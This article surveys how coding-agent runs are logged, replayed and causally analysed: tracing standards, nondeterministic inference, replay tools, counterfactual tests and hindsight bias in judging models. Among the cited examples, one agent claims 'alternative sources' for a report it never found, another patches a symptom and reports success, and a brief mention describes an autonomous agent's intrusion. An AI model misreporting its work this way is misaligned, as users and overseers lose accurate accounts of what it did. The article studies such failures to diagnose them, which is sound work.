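Incomplete logs are a practical problem. Kuan told Help Net Security that an autonomous agent took about 17,600 actions over five days in the July intrusion at Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models. He said investigators could retrieve only some of its logs. Kuan has a financial interest in this problem because he plans to fund his work with a hosted witness service. He says most of the package's users are still engineers and security researchers trying it out.

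### Tracing standards, privacy and retention

Many developers use OpenTelemetry, an open standard for collecting data about running software, instead of writing their own recorder. Its conventions for generative AI define common names for details such as the model, operation type and token count, so one company's tool can read another's traces. Jarmak points out that sharing names doesn't make a run reproducible. Two tools can both show that a model call took place even if neither can reconstruct what the model received.

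Logs usually omit the most important content unless someone asks for it. The 2025 versions of the conventions make instructions, messages, tool arguments and tool results opt-in, so recording software should leave them out until the developer turns them on. A default trace of step 4 could therefore contain the model's name, the tool's name, the duration and the token count, but not the path `billing/totals.py` or the search results.

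Individual products may record more. In July 2025, Anthropic added shell command parameters to one of Claude Code's OpenTelemetry events, which helps identify files read through `cat` and `sed`. The changelog also lists a debug setting that logs all requests.

It makes sense to leave the content out by default, because a full request contains proprietary source code and may contain passwords if the agent has printed a configuration file. Test data can also include real customers' names. Jarmak recommends rules for individual fields, so that a team can permanently delete secrets, encrypt source code and keep the rest readable. She also wants the record to mark anything removed under these rules, because otherwise a reviewer can't tell a redacted file path from one that the harness never captured.

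Deciding how long to keep the log involves a similar trade-off. Keeping everything builds up a store of sensitive material, but if a team deletes everything after a few weeks, it can't investigate an error that a customer notices in the next quarter's invoices. A reasonable compromise is to keep the hashes and the commit for longer than the full text. A reviewer can then recover the version of `totals.py` that the agent started from, but not any edits that the agent or the developer hadn't committed.

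The law seldom dictates what a coding agent must log. Article 12 of the EU AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime, and the companies that provide or use them must generally keep those logs for at least six months. *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (National Law Review, July 2026) reports that the EU has moved the high-risk duties to 2 December 2027 and, for AI in regulated products such as medical devices, 2 August 2028. Ordinary use of a coding agent isn't on the Act's list of high-risk uses, which covers areas such as recruitment, education and law enforcement, but the logging duty could apply if an employer used the agent to evaluate programmers. When an agent only helps write a high-risk system's software, the duty applies to that system and not to the agent's choice of files.

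## Differences between runs, and replaying a run from its record

Even with a complete log of the billing run, a developer who starts the task again will probably see the agent take a different path. In the invented example, the agent opens `totals.py`, `rounding.py` or the test file with probabilities of 0.55, 0.30 and 0.15. The probability that two runs open the same file next is

0.55² + 0.30² + 0.15² = 0.415

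If a run contained five independent steps of this kind, two runs would agree on all five with probability 0.415⁵, or about 1.2%.

Most steps in a real run are more predictable than this, but there are more of them. Suppose that at each step the agent makes one choice 95% of the time and a single alternative the other 5%. Two runs then agree on one step with probability 90.5%, but on 50 steps in a row with probability only 0.7%.

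Real steps aren't independent. Once two runs have opened different files, their contexts differ, and so do the probabilities at the next step. The runs can still end up having read the same files, for example if one reads `totals.py` and then `rounding.py` while the other reads them in the opposite order. The calculation doesn't count such runs as agreeing, because it only covers exact agreement at every step.

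### How far repeated runs differ

In *Does Code Cleanliness Affect Coding Agents?*, Trivedi and Schmitt (2026) ran Claude Code with Sonnet 4.6 on 33 tasks, ten times each on a tidier and a less tidy version of the repository. Across ten attempts at the same task on the same version, the highest input token count was typically about 2.5 times the lowest. In the most extreme case, ten attempts on the tidier code ranged from 1.4 to 10.6 million tokens. The number of files the agent read varied even more, though Trivedi and Schmitt give no figure.

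With this much variation, comparing single runs is unreliable. Over all tasks, the agent used 7.1% fewer input tokens on the tidier code, but on individual tasks the difference ranged from 47% fewer to 44% more. Trivedi and Schmitt warn that a difference of around 10% on one task may be noise. A developer who adds a line to `AGENTS.md`, runs the task once and sees the agent read fewer files therefore has very little evidence that the line caused the change.

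The results can vary too. In *Identical Runs, Different Results*, Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka (2026) had agents improve a program that predicts late flights. They combined three agents with two models and ran each of the six pairings 52 times, with the same data, prompt, computing budget and type of machine. They scored each delivered program by AUC, the chance that it ranks a late flight above an on-time one.

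Among the runs that followed the task's rules, the standard deviation within a typical pairing of agent and model was 0.0107. The averages of the best and worst pairings were only 0.0095 apart, so chance variation between runs affected the result about as much as the choice of pairing. When Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka compared pairings that used the same model on three runs each, the weaker one did better in 28% to 44% of the possible draws. They didn't measure which files the agents read. Xu and colleagues, who compared sets of tools, found that agents could read different files and still produce similar fixes, so we can't tell from the variation in results how much the reading varied.

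### Sampling and rounding errors

Sampling is the most obvious cause of these differences. The model gives every possible next token a score z, and the serving software turns the scores into probabilities using a setting called temperature, T:

pᵢ = exp(zᵢ / T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ / T)

Suppose only two tokens are possible, with scores of 2.0 and 1.4. At a temperature of 1, their probabilities are about 0.65 and 0.35. At 0.2, they are about 0.95 and 0.05. At 0, the software takes the token with the highest score, a method called greedy decoding. This removes the random draw, so the same context should always produce the same text.

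Two runs on the same input often produce different text, even when the model always picks the highest-scoring token, because computers round after each addition and the order of the additions can change the result. In double-precision arithmetic, (0.1 + 0.2) + 0.3 gives 0.6000000000000001, while 0.1 + (0.2 + 0.3) gives 0.6. A language model adds up long lists of numbers in every layer. If two tokens have almost the same score, a tiny rounding difference can change which one scores higher. The model then continues from a different token, and the rest of the text can differ even more.

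The order of the additions can depend on other people's requests, because a server processes several requests together in a batch, and the programs that do the arithmetic split their sums differently for different batch sizes. A busy server forms different batches from a quiet one, so the same request can produce different text at different times. Willison (2025) quotes an analysis by Thinking Machines Lab, an AI company, which identifies this effect of batch size as the main reason that nearly all servers give varying results. The lab rejects the common explanation that parallel calculations finish in a random order, since a typical pass through the model contains no step where that order would matter.

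In *AgentReplay*, Pan, Wang and colleagues (2026) ran an open-weight Qwen model with greedy decoding 50 times on each of two coding tasks, one from Astropy and one from SymPy, both Python libraries. The standard deviation of the number of tool calls was 9.5% of the mean for Astropy and 28.9% for SymPy. The agent got stuck repeating tool calls and text in 31 of the SymPy runs and none of the Astropy runs. Because the tools ran live, rounding errors may not explain all of this variation.

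Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka cite a larger experiment by Bjarnason and colleagues (2026), who ran six agent configurations ten times each on all 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified, at two temperatures. Even at temperature 0, the share of tasks solved varied between runs, with a standard deviation of more than 1.5 percentage points. The runs diverged within the first few percent of their tokens, often long before an agent would normally start editing.

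### Changed tools, models and harnesses

The context can also change between runs. A colleague may have edited `rounding.py`, a test may time out on a slow machine, or a web page may have new content. Even if the repository hasn't changed, `ripgrep` may list the same matches in a different order because it searches files in parallel, unless the harness turns on sorting. If the agent tends to open the first result, the order alone can change which file it opens next.

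The model may change as well. Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka fixed their agents' versions and their models' names, but they point out that a hosted model's build and routing can change at any time without the customer knowing. The variation between their runs includes any such changes.

Changes to the harness are easier to document. Anthropic's April 2026 postmortem on Claude Code gives dates for three of them. The lower default reasoning effort applied from 4 March to 7 April, and the bug that kept deleting earlier reasoning lasted from 26 March to 10 April. From 16 to 20 April, a new instruction told the model to write at most 25 words between tool calls. Anthropic withdrew it after removing individual lines of the instructions to test their effects and finding that it caused a 3% drop on one evaluation.

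Two developers who gave Claude Code the billing task on 15 and 17 April could therefore have used the same model with different instructions. The changes did not affect Anthropic's API, which developers use to call its models directly, so testing the model alone would not have revealed them.

Anthropic at first found the complaints hard to distinguish from normal variation in user feedback, partly because each change reached different users at different times. The bug was especially hard to reproduce because rerunning the billing task in a fresh session would not have triggered it, even with the same version of Claude Code. But a copy of the original requests would have shown that the earlier reasoning was missing.

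### Inference that repeats exactly

Developers can prevent the rounding differences by making inference (running a trained model to produce text) batch-invariant. The arithmetic programs then add numbers in the same order regardless of how many requests the server is processing. Thinking Machines Lab released code for this in September 2025. The same month, LMSYS announced in *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) that SGLang, an open-source program for running language models on a server, had adopted the method for matrix multiplication, attention and normalisation.

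The fixed order slows inference because it rules out some of the ways servers normally speed up their sums. Morph's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2026) puts the overhead at about 34%, and compares 80 different outputs in 1,000 identical runs with a match rate of 100% under batch-invariant arithmetic. Morph has an interest in the subject, since it sells a model for applying code edits and advertises deterministic results. EigenAI, another system for deterministic inference, reports exact repetition with negligible loss of speed, but on a fixed type of graphics processor.

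A developer who runs an open-weight model on their own server can accept this drawback to get exact repetition. With a hosted model, the provider decides whether to offer exact repetition, and setting the temperature to 0 does not guarantee it.

A step can repeat exactly even at a temperature above 0. Software draws its random numbers from a generator that starts from a number called the seed. If the probabilities and the seed are the same, the software draws the same token. To estimate how often the agent opens `totals.py`, the developer therefore has to change the seed between runs, because 100 runs of the step with the same seed will all repeat one draw.

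Running a model at temperature 0 can hide how close the choice between two files was. Suppose the choice depends on one token, with a probability of 0.51 for the start of `totals.py` and 0.49 for the start of `rounding.py`. With batch-invariant inference, the model would select `totals.py` in 100 out of 100 runs at temperature 0. The developer might conclude that `rounding.py` was an unlikely choice, although the two were almost tied.

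### From reading a record to running everything again

When developers say that they "replayed" a run, they may mean several different things:

| Method | What the model does | What the tools do | What it can show |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading back the record | Nothing | Nothing | What the agent did |
| Full replay | Nothing, its recorded answers are reused | Nothing, their recorded results are reused | Whether the harness's own code still handles this run in the same way |
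| Replay from a cut point | Runs at chosen steps | Run at chosen steps | What happens after the same beginning if some steps run again or use new code |
| Live rerun | Runs at every step | Run at every step | What the agent does with the same task now |

In a full replay of the billing run, the agent opens `totals.py` every time because the harness takes the model's answer from the record. Even a hundred successful replays are therefore no evidence that the model would choose that file again. To test that, the developer has to replay the record only through the search results and then run the model live from there.

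Pan and colleagues use another kind of replay to compare the speed of servers. The model processes the recorded context and computes its scores as usual, but the software replaces each token the model would have selected with the recorded one. The run always follows the original path, and the model still does all the computation needed to generate it. This replay doesn't measure how often the path would recur, but it does produce the model's scores along the path, which a developer with access to the weights could save.

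### Turning a recorded failure into a test

Chawla and Koul (2026) built *Chronicle*, a tool for full and cut-point replay. The developer marks each point where the agent calls the model, calls a tool or decides which step comes next. Each time the agent passes one of these points, Chronicle saves the input, the output and details such as the model version. It numbers entries that share a name in order, so the third model call in a loop becomes `agent[3]`.

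Chronicle was tested on six small failures, each with one model call, one tool call and a second model call. In one, a user asked to sell about $1,000 worth of shares, but the agent read the amount as a number of shares and sold 1,000 of them for about $190,000. The repair was a limit in the tool that blocks such an order. Chronicle tests the repair by taking the first model call from the record and running the new version of the tool on the same faulty order.

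In all six cases, the cut-point test failed with the old tool and passed with the repaired one. A simpler test that took every step from the record failed with both, because it never ran the new code. Chawla and Koul also made 192 small changes to the repaired tools. The cut-point tests detected 51 of them, and the simpler tests detected none. Most of the undetected changes had no effect on the recorded input, and none allowed the original unsafe action.

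Recording added a median of 23 microseconds each time the agent passed a marked point, or 0.008% of a model call that takes 300 milliseconds. Calls to a real model on a laptop took about three seconds, and their duration varied so much that recording made no measurable difference. The added time is therefore not a good reason to leave out a decision record.

Full replay gave identical results in all 20 repetitions. The model in these tests was a simple program with fixed answers, so the results show that the replay mechanism works but don't show that a real model would repeat its choices. The failures had only three steps, while a coding agent may take 50 and run several tool calls in parallel. Chronicle doesn't yet capture parallel calls.

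Chronicle stops with an error if the agent makes a recorded call more or fewer times than in the original run. It doesn't detect a change in the order of calls with different names if each is still made the same number of times. A call that the developer forgot to mark runs live during the replay, and Chronicle doesn't check it.

### What counts as the same run

Developers have to decide what to compare before they can say whether a rerun matched the original. Khatchadourian (2026), in *Replayable Financial Agents*, proposes separate comparisons of the final decision, the set of tools used, their order, their arguments and their results. He applied the first three to 2,957 recorded runs of agents handling invented financial cases.

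In one task, Claude Sonnet 4 had to decide whether to repair faulty data automatically, isolate it or pass the problem to a person. It worked on each of 50 cases three times. It reached the same decision all three times in 84% of the cases, used the same set of tools in 56%, and called them in the same order in only 26%. In a case with a negative share price, the agent decided to isolate the record in all three runs but called the tool for alerting a person in only one.

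The opposite also happened in three cases from another task, where a different model called the same tools in the same order every time but reached different decisions. Runs can therefore agree in their tool calls or in their decisions without agreeing in both.

Tool names alone are too coarse for comparing runs of a coding agent. If one run opens `totals.py` and another opens `rounding.py`, both logs contain "read file", so the comparison would treat them as the same. Explaining why the agent read a particular file requires at least the arguments to the tool call, and even those may not be enough if the file changed between runs.

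The number of repetitions also affects the result. Khatchadourian gives the example of an agent that makes one decision 90% of the time and another 10%. The probability that all k runs agree is 0.9ᵏ + 0.1ᵏ, which is 73% for three runs and 43% for eight. A model tested three times will therefore look more consistent than the same model tested eight times. In his own data, the hosted models had three runs per case and the local ones eight, so their percentages aren't directly comparable.

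His records also show that a log can contain incorrect information about the conditions of a run. The logs for the Claude models listed a temperature of 0, but the requests omitted the setting, so the provider's default applied. Someone who trusted the log would have taken the variation as evidence about temperature 0.

### When the replayed agent asks for something new

Once the model runs live, it may need information that the original run never collected. Suppose the developer replays the billing run from just before the file choice, and this time the model chooses `rounding.py`, but the record contains only the text of `totals.py`. Khatchadourian notes that a fixed list of responses isn't enough here and that the experiment needs an explicit rule for unmatched calls, but he doesn't prescribe one.

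The worst rule would be to return the next recorded result regardless of the request, because the model could receive the text of `totals.py` after requesting `rounding.py`. Chronicle's lookup could allow this if the developer runs the model live but takes the file reads from the record, because it finds results by the call's name and number, and both would match. A safer lookup also compares the arguments.

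For file reads and searches, it is usually best to keep a copy of the repository as it was at that step, including any uncommitted edits. If the agent requests `rounding.py`, the harness reads it from the copy and marks the result as new. It should restore the copy before each attempt, because the previous attempt may have edited files. This doesn't work for a web page or an outside service whose earlier state nobody saved. The harness can call the service live and note that the conditions have changed, or it can stop and record the step at which the run diverged from the recorded run.

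Stopping the replay is more cautious, but the developer still has to count the stopped runs. If the replay stops whenever the agent opens a file other than `totals.py`, the agent will have opened `totals.py` in every completed run. Counting only the completed runs would make a choice with a 55% probability appear to happen every time.

### A claim of perfect determinism

*Governing Dynamic Capabilities* (Zhou, March 2026) appears to contradict all of this. It states that "code-generating agents achieve perfect determinism" and bases part of a security system on that claim. The system reruns an agent's declared model on the recorded input. If the new output differs too much from the old one, an auditor can suspect that someone swapped the model.

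Zhou's supporting experiment doesn't describe any agents working through a task. It sent single prompts to nine models at temperature 0, repeated each ten times, and measured how many characters matched:

match = (positions with the same character in both outputs) / (length of the longer output)

Two outputs from the same model scored 0.538 on average, with model averages ranging from 0.987 for Claude Haiku 4.5 to 0.169 for Kimi K2.5. The measure is harsh, since one extra character near the beginning shifts everything after it and can bring the score for two nearly identical programs close to zero. Even so, the results don't support the word "perfect". The averages cover six types of task, not only code, but Zhou writes elsewhere in the paper that pairs of code outputs either match almost completely or score below 0.5, so some code outputs did differ.

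The other studies also repeated something much larger than a single response:

| Study | What it repeated | What it held fixed | What could still vary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhou | One response to one prompt | Prompt, model name, temperature 0 | Server load and routing |
| Pan and colleagues | A whole coding run | Task, model, greedy decoding | Batches, tool results, every later context |
| Trivedi and Schmitt | A whole coding run | Task, code, model, harness | Sampling, server, tool results, every later context |
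| Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka | A whole run on a machine-learning task | Data, prompt, budget, agent version, model name | Sampling, the hosted model's build and load, every later context |

This difference explains most of the conflict. Suppose a model gives exactly the same response to the same context 98% of the time. It would look almost perfectly consistent in a test of single prompts, but the probability that it follows its original path throughout a 50-step run is 0.98⁵⁰, or about 36%. After the first deviation, the model no longer receives the same context, so its consistency on identical prompts doesn't return it to that path. Zhou's claim might hold for some models and short coding prompts, but it can't be extended to an agent that chooses its own files.

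### Repeating a choice and explaining it

A choice that varies between runs can still have an identifiable cause. The odd tool choices in Claude Code appeared in only some sessions, but Anthropic traced them to the bug that deleted earlier reasoning. It could fix the bug even though nobody could have predicted which tool the agent would pick in a particular session.

A developer may be able to reproduce a choice exactly without knowing why the agent made it. For example, with batch-invariant inference and the recorded context and seed, the agent might open `totals.py` in 100 runs out of 100. Because the context is the same in every run, the developer can't tell from these runs, or from more like them, which part of it mattered.

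## Testing a reason by changing the input and running again

The developer can run a counterfactual test on the decision record to find out which part of the context mattered. They change one part of the recorded context, sample the next action many times from both the original and changed versions, and compare how often the agent opens the file.

Each run can stop after that one action. *Beyond Skill Evolution* (2026) uses this test to improve how a harness manages its context, and gives two reasons for not rerunning the whole task. A full rerun costs more, and its later steps may diverge for reasons unrelated to the change.

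### How many samples it takes

Suppose the developer suspects that the agent considers `rounding.py` mainly because the search printed its path. With the original context, the agent opens that file next with probability 0.30. The developer deletes the line that names it, and the probability falls to 0.05 (these numbers are invented). The developer sees only how often the agent opens the file in the samples, so the difference of 25 points comes with a 95% interval of about

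± 1.96 × √[p₁(1 − p₁)/n + p₂(1 − p₂)/n]

Here p₁ and p₂ are the two probabilities and n is the number of samples from each version. With 30 samples each, the interval is ±18 points, so the true effect could be from 7 to 43 points. The developer can conclude that the line matters, but not how much. Halving the interval requires four times as many samples, so an interval of ±5 points takes about 400 from each version. The formula is also rough for small samples. For example, at a probability of 0.05, the developer should expect only one or two openings in 30 runs.

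Testing many passages also produces false positives. If the developer tests 20 passages that have no effect, on average one will still appear to matter at the 95% level. A sensible approach is to screen the candidates with 30 samples each, then retest the promising ones with several hundred new samples.

### What else the change affects

Deleting the line for `rounding.py` also shortens the search results and moves the test file up one place. If the tool had printed "3 matches", that count no longer matches the list. To keep the length and order the same, the developer can replace the line with one for an unrelated file, such as `billing/export.py`. Mendi and Bent took the same precaution by using neutral filler when they cut out a model's reasoning. Moving the original line to the end tests the effect of its position.

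The result also depends on where the developer restarts the model. If the restored context already includes the sentence "I'll start with `totals.py`", deleting a search result will hardly change the next call. The search results may have had their effect earlier, by leading the model to write that sentence. To measure this effect, the developer has to restart right after the search and let the model write new reasoning.

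A test that shows no effect can also mislead. If the task and `AGENTS.md` both point to the billing folder, the agent may still go there after the developer removes one of the hints. The developer would have to remove both to see that they mattered.

Sometimes the cause is outside the context. The model may write a correct search command, and the shell may then drop a backslash before the search runs. The log shows the correct command and an empty result, so the model appears to have given up on the right folder for no reason. *Do Tool Calls Execute as Intended?* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2026) examined 47,828 shell calls that Claude Code and Codex made on Windows. Among Claude Code's Bash calls containing code, escape sequences or long text, 12.0% changed before reaching the program. When the researchers attributed the production failures from the trajectories alone, 95.1% appeared to be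 the model's fault, although altered calls caused more than half. Their test replays a recorded run with only the suspected fault repaired, which is also a counterfactual test but changes the harness instead of the context.

### Which sentence made the action likely

A developer with access to token probabilities can also measure influence without sampling, by using the model to compute how probable the exact text of the recorded tool call is under different contexts. In *The Why Behind the Action*, Qian, Wang and colleagues (2026) do this in two stages.

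They first divide the history into components, such as the user's request or one tool result, and add them back one at a time. Each component's score is the resulting gain in the log-probability of the recorded action a:

gᵢ = log p(a | C₁ … Cᵢ) − log p(a | C₁ … Cᵢ₋₁)

In the billing example, the call that opens `totals.py` might have a probability of 0.001 given only the standing instructions, 0.02 after the task is added, and 0.55 after the search results are added. The task then scores log 20, or 3.0, and the search results score log 27.5, or 3.3. These scores depend on the order in which the components are added, because each score measures only what its component adds to the earlier ones.

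The second stage scores each sentence s in a high-scoring component, where C is the context up to the end of that component:

Drop = log p(a | C) − log p(a | C without s)

Hold = log p(a | s) − log p(a | C)

Drop measures how much the action depends on the sentence, and Hold measures how much the sentence alone supports the action. Qian and colleagues add the two. The full-context terms cancel, leaving log p(a | s) − log p(a | C without s). Suppose the call that opens `rounding.py` has a probability of 0.05 without its search line and 0.10 given that line alone. The line then scores log 2, or 0.69, regardless of the full-context probability. Drop is the deletion test on a logarithmic scale. Hold is harder to interpret because it depends on what the model would do with a single sentence and no task, which never happens in a real run.

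The method gives plausible results on their examples. In one, an agent failed to find a report the user had asked for, claimed to have found "alternative sources", and wrote a training manual anyway. The user's own request, which had described the report's findings, scored highest, above every search result. This is evidence against the agent's claim about where its material came from.

The test used only eight trajectories, all from one model, Llama-3.1-70B. The researchers designed seven of them for the test, and none involved choosing a file in a repository. To check the sentence scores, five people marked the sentences they thought had contributed most to each action, and the researchers kept those that all five had marked. The top-scoring sentence was one of these in 93.75% of cases, compared with 81.25% for the deletion score alone. Those percentages correspond to 15 and 13 out of 16,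 so the difference may be only two cases. The annotators could also judge only which sentences looked like reasons. Kalyvas and colleagues found that explanations closer to human judgement weren't necessarily more faithful, so agreement with annotators is weak evidence that the method finds causes.

### Whether the choice changed the result

A developer may know why the agent opened `totals.py` and still not know whether opening it made the fix fail. That depends on what would have happened if the agent had done something else at the same point. He and colleagues define the effect of replacing action a at step t with action a′ as

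θₜ(a, a′) = E[Y(a′) − Y(a) | prefix]

Y is the final outcome, for example 1 if the fix works and 0 if it doesn't, and E is the average over many continuations from the same prefix. If the agent fixes the invoice in 60% of continuations after opening `totals.py` and in 85% after opening `rounding.py`, the effect is 25 percentage points. If it always reads both files before editing, the effect may be close to zero, even if the reason for its first choice was clear.

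When the developer restarts the agent many times from one prefix, random sampling leads some runs to open `totals.py` and others to open `rounding.py`. The task is equally difficult in every run, so its difficulty can't explain a difference in their results. But the runs may also differ in the reasoning the model wrote before the call, which may affect the outcome too if it stays in the context.

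This comparison also requires both actions to occur. He et al. restarted their agent several times at each of ten points, and at five of them it took the same action every time. At such points, the researcher has to force the other action by executing it and inserting its real result, since an invented result would test something else.

### Finding the step where a run went wrong

Shah (2026), in *Causal Agent Replay*, offers a tool for testing the steps of a failed run. It supports five changes at a chosen step:

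| Operation | What changes | In the billing example |
|---|---|---|
| `do_resample` | The model draws the same action again | Choose a file again from the same context |
| `do_action` | The tool forces a particular action | Open `rounding.py` |
| `do_observation` | A different tool result | Search results without `rounding.py` |
| `do_context` | An edited history | No mention of the billing folder in `AGENTS.md` |
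| `do_policy` | A different model from this step on | Another model chooses the file |

After the change, the agent continues to the end, and a function supplied by the developer scores the outcome. Repeating this gives a distribution of outcomes.

Resampling an early step also resamples everything after it, which can make a harmless step look like the cause of a failure. Suppose the agent searches, opens `totals.py`, patches the symptom there and reports success. If the developer restarts it at the search, 40% of the new runs fix the real error. Restarting at the file choice also fixes it in 40% of runs, restarting at the edit in 5%, and restarting at the report in none. The search seems to matter only because restarting there makes the agent choose its file again.

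Under Shah's rule, the point of commitment is the latest step whose effect has a confidence interval that excludes zero. With 20 runs per step, a single rescue at the edit would not be enough to exclude zero, so the point of commitment would be the file choice. With 400 runs and 20 rescues, it would be the edit. The result therefore depends partly on how many runs the developer can do.

Some failures occur only when the agent makes two mistakes. Suppose the billing fix fails only if the agent opens the wrong file and skips the rounding test, and in the recorded run it did both. Shah divides the responsibility using Shapley values, a game theory method that averages each step's contribution over every order in which the steps could be added.

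In one of Shah's artificial tests, a resampled step goes wrong with probability 0.3. Resampling both steps gives a failure probability of 0.3², or 0.09. Keeping one mistake raises this to 0.30, and keeping both raises it to 1. A mistake adds 0.21 if it is the first one kept and 0.70 if it is the second, for an average of 0.455. Shah's estimates were 0.44 and 0.45, and about zero for a third step that didn't matter. By the same arithmetic, resampling from each step in turn would assign 0.91 to the earlier mistake and 0.70 to the later one, although together they raised the chance of failure by only 0.91.

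Shah validated both methods only on such artificial processes, where the true cause was known. This necessary check shows that the estimators recover causes planted in simple cases, but not how well they work on a coding agent that takes 50 steps.

### A counterfactual about one draw

All these tests compare frequencies, but a developer may care about one run. In the earlier search-order example, the agent opens `totals.py` in 55% of runs when the file comes first and in 40% when it comes last. Suppose that in this run the file came first and the agent opened it. Would the agent still have opened it if it had come last?

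To answer this, researchers write the random choice in a form called Gumbel-max:

action = argmaxₖ (log πₖ + gₖ)

Here πₖ is the probability of option k, and gₖ is random noise drawn separately for each option from a fixed distribution, the Gumbel distribution. The option with the largest sum wins, and each option wins with exactly its probability πₖ. The advantage of this form is that it separates the context, which sets the probabilities, from the luck of the draw. The developer can then change the context and keep the luck:

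| File | Probability, `totals.py` first | Probability, `totals.py` last | Noise | Sum, `totals.py` first | Sum, `totals.py` last |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| `totals.py` | 0.55 | 0.40 | 0.2 | −0.40 | −0.72 |
| `rounding.py` | 0.30 | 0.40 | 0.5 | −0.70 | −0.42 |
| `test_billing.py` | 0.15 | 0.20 | 0.4 | −1.50 | −1.21 |

With this noise, the agent opens `totals.py` when it comes first and `rounding.py` when `totals.py` comes last. In this draw, position decided the choice.

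Normally nobody records the noise, but the observed choice rules out every combination in which the agent would have opened another file. The remaining combinations give the same split as the earlier example, where 15 of the 55 openings, or 27%, depended on position.

That figure depends on an assumption that this kind of experiment can't check, because repeated runs fit the alternative equally well. If the changed context came with completely new noise, the agent would still open the file in 55% of runs with the original context and 40% with the changed one, but 60% of the original openings would not have happened.

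A language model also samples tokens, not files. Pona, Kazemi and colleagues (2025), in *Abstract Counterfactuals for Language Model Agents*, point out that this method, when applied to tokens, always favours the token the model originally wrote. In their example, an agent in a text game meets a bear and picks option 2, to hide. When the bear becomes a lion, option 2 means facing the animal, but the method still makes "2" more likely. A coding agent that picks from numbered search results would have the same problem if someone reordered the list. Pona and colleagues instead group actions by meaning, such as cautious or brave, and reason about the groups. For a coding agent, all the commands that open the same file could form one group, but they tested their approach only on a game and on generated biographies and Reddit comments.

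Keeping the noise fixed can also save samples. In the deletion test, using the same noise for both versions would reduce the number of pairs needed for an interval of ±5 points from about 400 to about 290, if the developer could apply the noise directly to the choice of file. Shah considers this hard when the contexts differ, because the agent's texts soon diverge and the same noise then applies to different words.

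### Effects too small to find

He and colleagues tried to measure the effects of individual steps on a real coding agent, the one that tended to open paths its tools had just printed. They ran eight continuations from each of 190 points in 38 tasks and scored each continuation by the share of the correct files that the agent named. The experiment used 1,901 continuations and took 12.7 hours.

Of the 190 estimated effects, 5.3% were significant at the 5% level, which is about what chance would produce. None remained significant after correcting for the number of tests. At about half of the points, all eight continuations had the same score. The variation in scores depended mostly on the task, and the step's position and the type of tool explained almost none of it.

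The agent's choices may still have had an effect. With eight runs for each of two actions and a success rate near 50%, the 95% interval for the difference between them would be about ±49 percentage points, so only very large effects would be detectable. The agent also named the right files in nearly all tasks, which left little room for a different choice to improve the result. He and colleagues doubt that more replays alone would solve the problem, because the uncertainty comes mainly from the task. Their results still suggest that a developer may learn little from a few reruns of one failure.

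Weak measurements of single steps can still be useful in large numbers. In *Counterfactual Rollout Replay*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained a 14-billion-parameter model with a reward based on such comparisons. At up to four steps per run, they restored the earlier state, had the model try a different action, and subtracted the new result from the original one. They ran only one alternative per step, so each difference was −1, 0 or 1 and could easily be due to chance, but chance effects partly average out over 24,000 runs. The model solved 41.7% of the issues in SWE-bench Verified, compared with 36.7% for ordinary training that took the same time. A method can therefore improve an agent without explaining any single decision. This one would also reveal little about file choices, because its formula for selecting steps gives simple file reads the lowest priority.

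### Judges that know the ending

Asking a language model to read the whole trajectory and name the decisive step takes much less compute than replaying it, but it isn't very accurate. Shah cites a best result of about 14% on Who&When, a benchmark of failed agent runs. *DCFA* (2026), which has the model build a graph of likely causes first, reaches 42% on short, automatically generated traces but only 21% on hand-crafted ones, which average about 52 steps.

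Knowing the outcome can also bias the judge. Suppose the billing fix fails if the agent opens the wrong file or skips the rounding test, and each happens independently in half of the runs. Out of 100 runs, 25 succeed, 25 fail only because of the file, 25 fail only because of the test, and 25 contain both mistakes. In those last 25, running the test would not have prevented the failure, because the agent had already opened the wrong file. But a judge who reads the whole trace sees a skipped test shortly before the failure and may well blame that.

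The two mistakes also become correlated when the judge looks only at failed runs. Every failed run that included the test had opened the wrong file, compared with half of those that skipped it. Statisticians call this collider bias. It can make the earlier mistake seem less to blame when the later one also occurred, although neither affected the other.

He and colleagues tested whether judges show such a bias. They had the same model judge each of 70 runs twice, once with the full trace and the outcome and once with only the first 60% of the trace and no outcome. With the full trace, the judge blamed a later step than it did with the partial trace in 59 runs, and the same step in ten. On a scale from 0 for the start of the run to 1 for its end, the blamed step's average position was 0.21 with the partial trace and 0.75 with the full one. Two other judging models also blamed later steps when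 given the full trace.

The experiment itself causes part of this shift, because a judge can't blame a step it wasn't shown. If a judge always blamed the step three quarters of the way through whatever it was given, its choice would move from 0.45 to 0.75 without any bias. The measured shift was 0.54 rather than 0.30, so hindsight probably contributes. The experiment can't separate the effect of seeing later steps from the effect of knowing the outcome.

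When the judges had the full trace, 90% of the steps they blamed had opened or revealed a correct file, compared with 41% of all steps. The judges were evidently looking for relevant content, but a relevant step doesn't always affect what the agent does next. A long file may add thousands of tokens to the context without changing the agent's later steps, while a search that finds nothing adds almost no text but may lead the agent to abandon the right folder.

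### Tools with side effects and lost context

The harness doesn't have to execute the sampled calls to test only the next action, so if the agent proposes deleting a directory in three of 400 samples, nothing is deleted. Tests of the final outcome do have to execute the calls, and some calls send messages or change a database that nobody can reset. Shah excludes real tools with side effects and uses simulated ones.

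Li and colleagues' method requires an environment that can save its state and later resume exactly from that state. They kept only the 3,472 training tasks that behaved consistently in three reruns. Their method took 321 GPU hours, compared with 188 for ordinary training on the same number of original runs.

Compaction can prevent the test if the developer has only the transcript, because the transcript doesn't show what the model received afterwards. He et al. treat this as a failure that more data can't repair, because the record lacks something that influenced the choice. Compaction never occurred in their own runs.

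A developer who has saved the exact request can restore the summary and edit it, unless it is encrypted, as part of Codex's is. But removing `rounding.py` from the original search results has no effect if the summary still mentions the file. The developer would have to create a new summary from the edited history, and it may differ from the old one in other ways because the model samples it too.

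Since the harness controls compaction, a researcher can also test the effect of compaction directly by continuing a run from the same point with and without it. *TRACER* (2026) describes a similar experiment on a system that shortens each tool's output by a different amount. From a saved state, the researchers ran the agent with the usual shortening and with one tool's output kept in full, using the same three random seeds for both versions, and compared the cost of the remaining steps. If researchers counted file choices instead of costs, the same design could show whether shortening a search result makes the agent less likely to open `rounding.py`.

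## Reading the choice from the model's internal states

A counterfactual test can show that a search result mattered, but it may take hundreds of samples. In every run, the model produces activations before it produces the tool call, and several groups have tried to read the choice directly from them. If this worked for file choices, a developer might learn from a single run that the agent had nearly opened `rounding.py`.

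### One vector for each tool

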